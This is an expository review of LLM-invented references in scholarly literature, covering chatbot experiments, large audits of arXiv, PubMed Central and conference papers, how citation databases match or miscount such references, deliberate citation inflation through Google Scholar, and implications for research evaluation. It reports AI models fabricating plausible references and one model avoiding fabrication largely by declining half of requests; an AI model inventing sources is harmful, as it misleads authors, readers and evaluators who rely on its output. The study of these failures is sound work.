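Models invented references most often in fields where they probably had the least training text. The rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI, which publishes openly online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, which publishes mostly in subscription journals. All ten models also invented more references when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work (74.1%) than for "seminal and foundational" work (55.0%). Both figures exceed the overall rate, so they must come from only some of the prompts, and the direction of the difference is more informative than the figures themselves. An author who uses a chatbot to update a literature review is therefore asking for the references it is most likely to get wrong.

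Invented references also vary from one answer to the next. Of the titles given by only one model, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models rarely repeated false references already in the literature and generally made up different ones. Most non-existent works should therefore receive very few citations each, unless authors copy them from one another.

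Naser also gave the models the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained any. He concludes that asking for references causes the models to invent them. Anyone who asks for help with a literature review is requesting references, so the problem remains for that use.

In 2023 Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Naser found that newer models are not always better. The share of invented references fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Neither change reverses under the more lenient threshold.

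These experiments measure what a model suggests when nobody checks it. Estimating how many false references authors let through requires searching the papers themselves.

### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, published by Zhenyue Zhao, Yihe Wang and colleagues in May 2026, counted unmatched references and measured how far the number had risen since LLMs arrived. It covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 onwards. The papers were preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and a random tenth of recent journal articles in PubMed Central.

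Zhao, Wang and colleagues first dropped the 18.2% of references that gave no title, which left about 91 million. Their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* then describes a series of filters, each meant to remove references that looked false but were real.

| Step | References still unmatched |
|---|---|
| Search for the title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | 4.9% |
| Use GPT-4o-mini to remove news articles, policy documents and other non-academic sources | 2.33% |
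| Have the model correct wrongly extracted titles, then search again | 1.54% |
| Search Google Scholar for the rest | The final pool |

In the last step, the team accepted a reference if Google Scholar held the work itself or if at least three records mentioned it. One mention was not enough, because Google Scholar might have taken it from the paper they were checking.

The filters err towards accepting references, which makes the final count of invented ones too low. Two titles matched if they differed by up to three characters, or if the longer one began or ended with the shorter. An invented "Vitamin D deficiency in hospital nurses" could therefore match a real paper called "Vitamin D deficiency".

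Some references were unmatched even before ChatGPT, at a fairly stable rate, because of odd formatting or works that the databases lacked. Zhao and colleagues took this as the pre-LLM baseline and estimated the excess over it:

chance that a reference is unmatched in month t = α + εₜ + γ

Here α is the baseline in November 2022, γ adjusts for the venue of the cited work, since some journals are harder to find than others, and εₜ is the remaining excess. If 0.5% of references had been unmatched in November 2022 and 0.9% were unmatched in a later month with the same mix of venues, εₜ would be 0.4%. Multiplying εₜ by the number of references that month estimates how many were invented.

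| Collection | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues extended the monthly counts to December with an exponential curve and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, whose count they scaled up from the one-tenth sample. The SSRN rate of 1.91% is the highest in the table but the least reliable. With 767 invented references, that rate corresponds to only about 40,000 references that month, roughly a tenth of SSRN's monthly average before the filters, and this small set may be unusual.

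Two patterns connect the excess with LLMs. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more excess unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. Also, many more papers than before had a few unmatched references, while the share with at least half of their references unmatched barely increased, except on SSRN, where it grew by two percentage points. This pattern would result from authors accepting an LLM's suggestions without checking all of them, not from a handful of wholly fabricated papers.

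Anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would also add to the excess. A work cited in the month it came out may not be in the databases yet, whereas one that was new in 2022 has had three years to be added. The Google Scholar search should catch most of these cases, but a small bias matters when the excess is a few references in a thousand.

### Who makes the errors and who gets the credit

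The team could not tell which unmatched references an LLM had invented, so they gave each one a probability of being invented, equal to the excess divided by the sum of the excess and the baseline. When the excess equals the baseline, the probability is 50%. They used these probabilities to compare papers that had unmatched references with other papers from the same month and field.

Last authors on papers with invented references had published less before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, by 62% on arXiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also cited invented references more often, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

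By 2025 the gap in output had largely closed. On arXiv, authors who cited invented works had increased their output 1.93 times as much as the others had. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LLMs may enable inexperienced or careless researchers to write many unreliable papers. But researchers with few papers before 2023 were often at the start of their careers, when output tends to grow quickly, so part of the growth would probably have happened without LLMs.

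Many of the invented references also name authors who don't seem to exist. Their author names were 22% less likely to match a real profile than those in real references. When a name did match, the person had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references, and was somewhat more likely to have a male name. The matching rule may have exaggerated the differences in publications and citations, because it accepted a match only if the person had a paper on a similar subject. Authors named in real references normally meet this condition through the cited paper itself, but people whose names appear in invented references are more likely to meet it if they have published a lot.

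A reference to a nonexistent paper has no real work to credit, so it becomes a citation in the usual sense only if a database links it to a person or to a similar real work.

### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University became interested in false references after one got into his own work. He had used a chatbot to polish an article and had checked the references several times, but a journal editor still found one that didn't exist, as he told the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* in June 2026. He and his colleagues then examined about 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had added between January 2023 and February 2026, and published the results as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

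CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a team checked for fabricated references. The papers contained 126 million references, of which the team could verify 97.1 million. For each of these, a program fetched the record for the reference's identifier and compared it with the reference in the paper. Mismatches went through further filters, including an LLM, and the team then searched for the cited works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If they found the work in any of these, they recorded a reference error, and otherwise a fabricated reference. Human reviewers checked a sample and estimated the system's precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it labelled fabricated was not.

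Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In those seven weeks, one paper in 277 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate was 57% higher in review articles, which have long reference lists, than in other papers. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

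As on arXiv, the errors were thinly spread, with one or two in 91% of the affected papers. But in one 2025 article on a urological operation, 60% of the 30 references that the team checked were fabricated and attributed to real urologists. In another case, two authors published 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. The team saw signs of paper mills in this, and lists mill activity and changes in indexing, along with LLMs, among the possible causes of the rise.

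### Why the audits differ

The papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each. If 0.27% of those references are invented, that is 0.14 per paper, or roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. For papers published in the same archive a few months later, in the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues report a rate of 51.3 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times lower.

A small part of the gap comes from the number of references checked. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 per paper, so their rate per checked reference was about 0.013%, a twentieth of 0.27%.

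The team's selection of references matters far more. As Tay points out, the 97.1 million references they checked all had a PMID, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. An invented article has no PMID, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if the author, a chatbot or other software had attached another article's PMID. Invented references without a PMID were among the 29 million that the team did not verify, along with books, reports and articles from journals outside PubMed.

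The group of references without a PMID is easily large enough to contain the missing ones. Ten thousand papers with 51 references each have 510,000 references. If 23% of those lack a PMID, as in the Lancet audit, the group has about 117,000 references, and the two audits would agree if about 1.1% of them were invented.

The studies also differed in the evidence they required. Topaz and colleagues accepted a reference as real if any of four databases contained it, and a false reference may pass that test once Google Scholar has picked it up from the paper that cites it. Zhao and colleagues required three mentions. They also counted an excess without deciding whether any particular reference was false, whereas Topaz and colleagues can list all 4,046 references they judged false. The precision of 91% means that most references on this list are false, but it doesn't measure how many false references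 the list misses.

The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a lower bound, probably a very low one. The excess comes closer to measuring the whole problem but may include real references that are hard to find. A title search of the 29 million unverified references would show how much of the gap is due to missing identifiers.

Audits of computer science conferences, where AI use is high, show a similar divide. According to Tay's summary, *GhostCite*, a 2026 study of 56,381 papers from leading AI, machine learning and security conferences between 2020 and 2025, found invalid or fabricated references in 1.07% of papers, with an 81% increase in 2025. By contrast, at about 30 references per paper, the arXiv excess for August 2025 amounts to about 12 invented references per 100 papers. The difference in periods probably does not explain all of this gap.

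Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to a work that does not exist. Almost all were from 2025, and half came from the most recent conference.

Counts of suspicious references are much higher than counts of confirmed fabrications. According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), the detection company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, or 1.3%, for manual checking. The share of flags that are correct depends on the tool and can be low. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 of 464 candidates in a deliberately cautious manual check. At the field's main conference, SIGCSE TS, the confirmed number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. All 17 were in seven papers, so a few careless teams can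 change such a count substantially.

### What screening catches

Preprint moderators and journal editors have a chance to catch non-existent references. To measure how many get past moderation, Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were non-existent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't check reference lists systematically, so they were probably rejecting these papers for other faults. But accepted manuscripts far outnumber rejected ones, and the team estimates that 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation.

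Journals also removed few of the invented references from the papers they published. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This estimate covers only accepted papers, so if editors rejected some manuscripts because of their references, journals catch more than the roughly 15% it implies.

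A journal's standing offers limited protection against invented references. In PubMed Central, the top tenth of journals by impact had markedly fewer of them and the bottom tenth markedly more. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

In 2026 arXiv introduced a one-year submission ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check LLM output. Non-existent references count as such evidence. After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the rule in a thread on X. The rule still allows authors to use LLMs.

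Publishers have retracted some of the worst cases. Tay mentions a Springer Nature book on machine learning in which the publisher could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of 14 reportedly did not exist. Retraction is a harsh remedy for the typical affected paper, which has one false reference among fifty and may otherwise be sound. Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals automatically check every manuscript's references before peer review, screen papers they have already published, and correct or retract those whose conclusions depend on a false reference. They also want databases that track misconduct to give fabricated references their own category.

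Free programs can already do such a check by comparing reference lists with Crossref, OpenAlex and similar sources, but an editor would still have to look at the flagged references, most of which might be real works with poor records. Authors could do the same check with less effort, since they should know their sources, but many skip it. In the *GhostCite* survey of 97 researchers, 41.5% said they pasted ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them.

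### Whether the problem is disappearing

Retraction Watch, a blog that follows retractions and misconduct, headed its *Weekend reads* of 28 November 2026 "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The strongest recent evidence for this comes from Queen and Zou's *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), which retested 50 well-known findings about LLMs on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of them was Walters and Wilder's result that ChatGPT invented 55% of its references. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. Turner (2026), in a post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best current models invent references at a rate at or near zero.

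Queen and Zou classify the finding as expired, which they define as no more than a fifth of the original effect remaining on the fitted trend. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding can count as expired while some models still invent one reference in ten, and they say that some models still do. They also found that models still invented references on specialised subjects, though less often than before.

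A test of 26 models on biomedical references in September 2026 produced much worse results. The share of fabricated responses ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, and was 35.3% among the five models released in 2026. Only 31.8% of those five models' responses were correct in every detail, often because a model gave the right first author and made up the others. Walters and Wilder, however, requested short reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines, whereas the biomedical test scored individual references. When the biomedical test included models of several sizes from one developer, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Authors who use a free chatbot may well be using a small model.

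Some of the progress in reducing fabrication comes from models declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the biomedical test, but it answered only about half of the requests. An author is better off with no reference than with a false one, but a low rate obtained this way doesn't show that the model can recall the literature accurately.

Academic search assistants such as Consensus and Undermind address the cause more directly by first retrieving records from a database and giving each a label. The model writes its answer using the labels, and an ordinary program then rejects any label that is not in the retrieved set. An invented paper can get through only if the database contains a false record. Tay tested 100 references from these two tools and found no invented ones, though 14 had small errors such as a wrong year. A sample of this size could still contain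 no invented references if the true rate were as high as about 3%.

The published literature does not yet show a decline. The Lancet rate rose by 11% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with an average of about 30% a quarter since 2023. Seven weeks is too short a period to show that the trend has changed. Papers also lag behind models because publication takes 100 to 200 days from submission. An article that appeared in January 2026 was submitted between about June and September 2025. Papers written with the models of autumn 2026 will mostly appear in 2027.

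If references improve, submitted manuscripts would help to show why. Better models would reduce false references in manuscripts before any editor saw them, whether or not the journal checked references. Checks by journals would improve only the published versions, mainly at the journals that ran them. The effect of penalties such as arXiv's would be harder to distinguish from that of better models, because authors who fear a ban also correct their references before submitting. None of these changes would remove the false references already in print. Journals had corrected or retracted about 45 of the 2,810 papers with false references that Topaz and colleagues identified.

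## How databases turn references into citation counts

An invented reference changes an indicator only if a database counts it. Databases differ in how they handle references they can't match, so the same invented reference may add nothing to any count, give a real paper a citation, or create a new entry that looks like a paper.

### Matching a reference to a record

According to Tay, a citation index collects documents, extracts the reference list from each one, matches each reference to a work it already has on record, and counts the matches. Extraction splits a line of text into fields such as author, year, title, journal and DOI. Matching is harder, because authors abbreviate journal names in different ways, drop initials and mistype titles.

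A correct DOI identifies the cited work, because no two works share one. If the DOI is missing or leads nowhere, a program has to compare the other fields and link the reference to a work if they are similar enough. Suppose it scores two titles by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The database holds a paper called "Vitamin D deficiency in hospital patients". One author carelessly cites it as "Vitamin D deficiency in clinic patients", and another author's chatbot makes up "Vitamin D deficiency in hospital nurses". Each wrong title shares five words with the real one, out of seven, so both score 0.71. A program that links everything above 0.7 gives the real paper both citations, although only the first was meant for it, while a threshold of 0.8 excludes both.

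Real programs also compare authors, years and journals, but these comparisons don't always help. Naddaf and Quill examine an invented reference to a review in clinical psychology. The listed first author had published on the subject, the co-authors had published with the first author, the volume and pages were plausible for 2022, and the false DOI began like the journal's real ones.

### One invented reference in several databases

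Suppose the reference to the invented paper on nurses names a real nutrition journal and the year 2024, has no DOI, and isn't close enough to any real paper to be matched to it. According to Tay, the main databases would treat it as follows.

| Database | Treatment of an unmatched reference | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Keeps the text, which users can find with a special search | No paper or author gains, but the journal may |
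| Scopus | Keeps the text as a "secondary document" | No indexed paper gains |
| OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar | Appear to show only matched references | None |
| Google Scholar | May create an entry for the supposed work | The entry has its own citation count |

A journal named in an invented reference may gain in the Web of Science because of how Clarivate calculates the impact factor. Clarivate explains that the numerator includes any citation to the journal's title, whichever item the citing author meant. To find these citations, its editors keep a dictionary of abbreviations and common misspellings for each title. Clarivate's *Best Practices* adds that some of these citations are "unlinked", meaning that Clarivate could not connect them to a published item. By these rules, a 2025 paper's citation of an invented 2024 article would count towards the named journal's 2025 impact factor. Clarivate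 may catch some such cases, but the checks in its reference guide look for unusual patterns between journals, not for single invented references.

The effect is normally tiny. One such reference would raise the impact factor of the five-paper journal in the opening example from 8.0 to 8.2, but few journals are that small. The example journal in Clarivate's guide has 4,806 citations to 1,015 articles, and ten more citations would leave its impact factor at 4.7. If 0.27% of references were invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers in August 2025, and the invented references named journals and years in the same proportions as real ones, an impact factor of 8.0 would be too high by about 0.02. The error would be larger for famous journals if invented references named them more often than real ones do. It would also be hard to undo, because Clarivate corrects each year's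 figures only once and does not accept corrections for citations that it credited to the wrong journal.

A garbled reference that closely resembles a real paper can be counted as a citation for that paper's author. Google Scholar counted one such reference for Guillaume Cabanac, although it named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to his 2021 preprint. The citing paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Its authors had also used ChatGPT to help find references, and one of them, Brett Duane, told Naddaf and Quill that this was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion". In March 2026 the journal that published the citing paper corrected the reference to cite the preprint.

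Google Scholar's loose matching therefore gave Cabanac a citation that the authors later confirmed and that a stricter program would have missed. But it would also have credited him if the model had put his name and a similar title on a paper unrelated to his. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to name prolific, highly cited authors, so these authors could gain citations from loose matching. How often they do depends on each database's matching program, and database owners rarely publish the details.

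Strict matching makes invented references harder to study. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the company Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill that large databases might not index references they can't verify, so their records may not match the reference lists on publishers' websites. An analyst who searched OpenAlex for invented references would find few or none, however many the papers contained.

### Citation-only entries

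Google Scholar labels an entry "[CITATION]" when it has found a work only in other papers' reference lists. The title usually has no link, there is no abstract, and the details come from the citing papers, so they are often incomplete. Many of these entries are useful because they let Google Scholar count citations to works such as print-only books and Tay's blog posts. Tay suspects that several papers must list a work before Google Scholar creates an entry for it, but Google publishes no such rule.

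One of these entries, for an article that doesn't exist, had collected 43 citations. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, it returned a page from another journal that had only cited it as evidence that the article existed. The paid version sometimes identified the article as fake because it found a social media post by the supposed authors. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) summarises an essay by Williamson, who used Google Scholar to trace citations to an article he never wrote. He calls such references "zombie citations".

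Other software can make an invented work look more real. When a journal's website links readers to their own library, the library's system can turn a false reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with a button for requesting a copy. *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, therefore distinguishes finding a title from finding the work. The study found unverifiable references in 69 of the more than 3,200 papers it checked, which were mostly about AI in education.

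In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues looked up their unmatched references in Google Scholar and measured how many corresponded to no real publication but already appeared in other papers' reference lists. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. Some of these entries may be real works that the databases lack, but that would not explain such a sudden rise. Models mostly invent different references each time, so repeated ones suggest that authors copy them from one another or that search tools find them online.

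Invented references are harder to count when Google Scholar lists the works they name. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 false references. Sixty of them each name a different invented work, and the other 40 cite ten invented works four times each. If Google Scholar has picked up all of these works, an audit using this rule would count the 40 repeated references as real and report only 60 as false. The Lancet audit has a similar weakness because it treated any work with a Google Scholar record as real. In both audits, the more often authors cite an invented work, the less likely it is to be counted as invented.

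Zhao and colleagues also worry that future models will learn false references from the papers they train on. Tay thinks this unlikely, since any one false reference is a tiny part of the training text. Niimi's results support Tay's view, because GPT-4.1 began to recall real papers markedly better only at around 90 citations, about twice as many as the article with 43 had. Models are more likely to pick up a false reference through web search, where a single page citing it is enough.

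### Raising a profile on purpose

Anyone who can get documents into Google Scholar can use them to add citations to real papers. Computer-generated nonsense papers credited to an invented researcher, Ike Antkare, showed this in 2010. LLMs made it possible to do the same with text that reads like research. In 2024 Jutta Haider and colleagues collected papers from Google Scholar that contained phrases typical of ChatGPT's answers. About two thirds of the papers they examined contained undisclosed LLM text, according to Smarsly. That share can't be generalized to Google Scholar as a whole because the search targeted suspicious papers, but the study did show that Google Scholar was indexing them.

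Smarsly then used his own profile to test how much such documents could raise a profile. A colleague published two papers, drafted with ChatGPT's help, on a web page that Google Scholar indexes. Both had been revised and presented at a workshop, but not externally peer reviewed. The colleague released the second only after the first had appeared in Google Scholar. The first took 14 days to appear and the second took 19.

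| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| References | 110 | 115 |
| References to Smarsly's work | 50 | 75 |
| His total citations before and after indexing | 2,555 to 2,615 | 2,629 to 2,715 |

The two papers added 125 citations, about 5% of his total, in less than six weeks. His i10-index, the number of papers with at least ten citations, rose from 69 to 71 over the period, and his h-index stayed at 27.

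The h-index didn't move because a document can cite each paper only once. Let c₁ be the citations of a researcher's most cited paper, c₂ those of the next, and so on. To reach an h-index of t, the top t papers need t citations each, so the number of extra citations required is

max(0, t − c₁) + max(0, t − c₂) + … + max(0, t − cₜ)

and the number of documents required is t − cₜ, because the last of these papers is the furthest behind. For the five invented papers with 20, 9, 4, 3 and 0 citations, going from an h-index of 3 to 4 takes one citation in one document. Going to 5 takes eight citations (1 + 2 + 5) spread over five documents. Two documents can never raise anyone's h-index by more than two.

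An h-index is harder to inflate than a citation total only as long as documents are hard to produce. Maupin and colleagues needed about two hours to rewrite a published paper with an LLM. At that pace, ten documents would take about 20 hours and could raise an h-index by up to ten. The increase would usually be smaller, because few researchers have that many papers just below the threshold.

Smarsly's test showed that Google Scholar counted all or nearly all of the citations, even when they made up 65% of a reference list. The test covered one author, one platform and two documents, and Smarsly makes no claim about how common such manipulation is. The papers were genuine workshop papers with their own research questions, so the test didn't show that Google Scholar accepts worthless LLM text. It also didn't measure how much work the LLM saved.

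Others seem to have used the method in earnest. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes papers on several preprint servers that someone had plagiarised from real articles and attributed to authors who don't exist. The reference lists seemed designed to increase certain researchers' citation counts. Those researchers denied any involvement, and it is unclear who uploaded the papers. A researcher's citation count can thus rise without their involvement, and an evaluator who sees a sudden jump can't tell from the count who caused it. Some companies also sell citations and place them in other people's publications, according to Smarsly's review.

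### What the owners of the indexes have done

Clarivate has changed both its list of journals and its calculations. Since the 2025 release, the impact factor has excluded citations to and from retracted papers. Clarivate's guide, *Journal Citation Reports 2025*, reports that more than 4.6 million citations counted towards impact factors in the 2024 release, and that about 20,000 of them, or 0.4%, went to or came from papers that publishers had since retracted. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that the change affected 1% of journals and that none lost its impact factor. In the guide's examples, the impact factor of a journal with ten articles falls from 1.0 to 0.8, while that of a larger journal stays at 4.7.

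Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of the Web of Science, described the rule as a precaution in case such citations became more common. The rule does little about invented references, because journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98% of the papers in which the Lancet audit found them. Clarivate now excludes 0.4% of citations, which is not much more than the estimated 0.27% of references in biomedical papers that are invented, although many of these would never have counted towards an impact factor.

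Clarivate also withholds, or "suppresses", the impact factors of journals with abnormal citation patterns. It did this to four journals in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 16 journals whose self-citations made up 49% to 92% of the citations in their impact factors. The other four were in pairs in which one journal cited the other unusually often. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution*, for example, supplied 31% of the citations behind the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*. Quaderi told Zhang Nan that the number for 2026 was eight. Journals may have behaved better, or they may have learned to stay within the normal range for their field. False references scattered thinly over thousands of papers would not trigger this check.

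The strongest measure is removal from the index. When Clarivate has doubts about a journal, it puts the journal on hold and stops indexing new articles while its editors re-evaluate it. Clarivate eventually removes about 85% of the journals it puts on hold, according to its *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection*. A removed journal must normally wait two years before it can reapply. Since 2023, Clarivate has used AI tools to help choose which journals to re-evaluate. Quaderi told Zhang that the company is also developing tools to detect AI-generated fraud, but that human editors still decide whether to remove a journal. She added that citations had become a "currency" and that having many citations no longer means high quality.

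Clarivate put the journal Cureus on hold in September 2024 over the quality of its articles. Two months later, Retraction Watch (2024) reported that Cureus had closed six "academic channels", which let organisations choose their own editors. Critics had called several of those organisations paper mills. Clarivate removed the journal from the Web of Science on 27 October 2025. Cureus (2025) told its authors that articles published up to late September 2024 remain in the Web of Science, while later ones are missing from it but still covered by PubMed and Google Scholar. A doctor with five case reports in Cureus from 2023 and five from 2025 therefore has five in the Web of Science and ten in Google Scholar.

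Other databases have taken fewer publicly visible steps. Publishers deposit reference lists with Crossref, and some have added references that don't appear in the article. These references point to real works, often with correct DOIs, so matching programs accept them, and they spread to the databases that reuse Crossref's records. Crossref has responded by revoking membership, according to SciELO's *The Future of the Scientific Article in the Age of AI*. Scopus also drops journals, but neither Scopus nor OpenAlex seems to have announced a rule against invented references. A reader commented on Retraction Watch that several journals the Web of Science had put on hold or removed, including *Heliyon*, seemed unaffected in Scopus. OpenAlex's main protection is that it doesn't create entries for works found only in reference lists.

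### How much protection curation gives

Databases that select journals keep out most documents of the kind that Smarsly tested. His two workshop papers on a web page would add nothing to his count in the Web of Science, and neither would the fake preprints or the 1,655 backdated records on Zenodo. OpenAlex is more exposed because it treats a fake document with a DOI like any other record. It doesn't create entries for missing works, but the fake document's references can point to real papers.

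False references appear even in the journals that curated indexes select. Working with the company Grounded AI, Naddaf and Quill's team at *Nature* checked about 4,000 publications from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. It confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, including more than five publications from each publisher. Zhao and colleagues found markedly fewer invented references only in the top tenth of biomedical journals. In a curated index, the matching program is the main protection for authors' counts, because it leaves such references unlinked. The impact factor is less protected because a reference needs only the journal's name to count toward it.

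Journals can also manipulate their citation counts in a curated index without any false references. The *International Journal of Surgery* required authors to cite its reporting guidelines, and its 2022 impact factor of 15.3 was the second highest in surgery. If a journal publishes 1,000 articles a year and each must cite one guideline it published in the previous two years, it gains 1,000 citations. Dividing these by the 2,000 articles from those two years adds 0.5 to its impact factor. The 2022 impact factor had been available to authors and universities for years when Retraction Watch published an investigation of the practice on 12 March 2026. Clarivate put six of the publisher's journals on hold a week later.

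Selective databases miss some work, and *Heliyon* gives some idea of how much. Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* (2026) reported that Clarivate stopped indexing the journal's new articles in September 2024 and resumed in May 2026. In the meantime, the publisher audited the journal and issued 1,197 notices, including 687 retractions. The notices affected about 3% of everything the journal had published in 12 years, which implies a total of about 40,000 articles and a retraction rate of about 1.7%.

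If that rate held for the articles that the hold kept out, the index lost nearly 60 articles that did not deserve retraction for each one that did. That comparison is unfair to Clarivate, because retractions count only the bad articles that the audit found, and the journal might not have carried out so large an audit if its place in the index had not been at risk. Clarivate later added the missing articles, but someone who applied for a job in 2025 with a recent paper in *Heliyon* would have been missing that paper from their Web of Science record.

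Curated indexes miss much of the humanities and of the work published in national languages, so switching from Google Scholar to the Web of Science to avoid inflated counts would remove far more genuine citations from a historian's record than from a biochemist's. Google Scholar lets users hide citation-only entries in search results, which filters out invented works but also some real books. The setting doesn't remove fake documents that cite real papers. Finding those requires opening the citing documents, which is practical for one researcher's profile but not for a whole university's.

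## Using the indicators to judge researchers and journals

A university can check one researcher's citing documents by hand, but it usually compares dozens of candidates or departments by their indicators. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites a 2024 Springer Nature survey of 3,827 researchers in which only 2% reported purely qualitative assessment. Analysts also use the same indicators to describe science, for example to see whether a country's share of biology is growing, and some errors that are acceptable for that purpose are not acceptable when deciding about a person.

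### Describing science and deciding about people

Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, distinguishes inaccuracy, which makes any single result more likely to be wrong, from bias, which pushes the results of a whole group in one direction. Averaging reduces inaccuracy:

random error of an average = random error of one paper's score ÷ √(number of papers)

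Averaging does not reduce bias. Suppose the true average normalised citation score is 1.2 for A's papers and 1.0 for B's, and that chance typically raises or lowers each paper's score by 1.0. The table gives the probability that B ranks above A.

| | Two researchers, 5 papers each | Two departments, 500 papers each |
|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 38% | Under 0.1% |
| Random error, and B's scores are 0.25 too high | 53% | 79% |

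Real citation counts are skewed, so the percentages are rough. A bias of 0.25 is slightly less than the gap between two specialties in the earlier example, where LLMs raised citations in only one of them. Random error makes rankings of individuals unreliable even without LLMs. For departments, a large number of papers removes the random error, but it also makes a biased ranking more consistently wrong.

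Mistakes also do more harm when indicators are used to make decisions about people. A report on national science can give a range and be corrected the next year, but a candidate who misses a cut-off by one citation loses the job. People also try to raise a number that they know will decide their career, and they have little reason to do so when it only describes their field.

### The argument that LLMs make citation-based evaluation invalid

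Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman argue in *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?* that the large number of AI-generated papers makes publication counts and citation metrics less valid as proxies for quality.

1. Counts of papers and citations indicate quality only if papers cost effort and citations express a person's judgement.
2. LLMs reduce the effort and make some of the judgements.
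3. Nobody can correct the counts, because nobody can tell which papers and citations LLMs have affected.
4. The counts therefore no longer indicate quality.

The first premise is too strong. People usually defend citation counts by pointing to their agreement with expert judgement, whatever the citing authors were thinking. Thelwall (2025), in *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models*, considers it technically valid to use citations as quality indicators in the health, life and physical sciences and economics, because citations in these fields correlate weakly or moderately with expert scores. That correlation would exist even if many authors had never read what they cited.

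A weaker version of the premise still holds, because the correlation may depend on effort and judgement and may disappear if they do. Much of the evidence for the correlation comes from the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels score universities' research from 1* to 4* and the results influence government funding. The last REF, in 2021, covered work that appeared before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the correlation has lasted. Researchers could repeat the comparison after the next REF, and it would help if the organisers kept the scores of individual articles. Last time they destroyed them and published only the totals for each department.

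The second premise is true, but its effect on publication counts is better documented than its effect on citations. LLM users seem to post more preprints, and Rushforth and colleagues cite a report that submissions through ScholarOne, a manuscript system many journals use, rose by 33% between 2025 and 2026. Reference lists had changed little by mid-2024. Most invented references give no real paper a citation, so Lepori and colleagues consider them a lesser problem for citation studies. They worry more about LLMs adding real references to existing text. Analysts use references to trace which earlier ideas a paper grew from, and references added afterwards by word association wouldn't show this.

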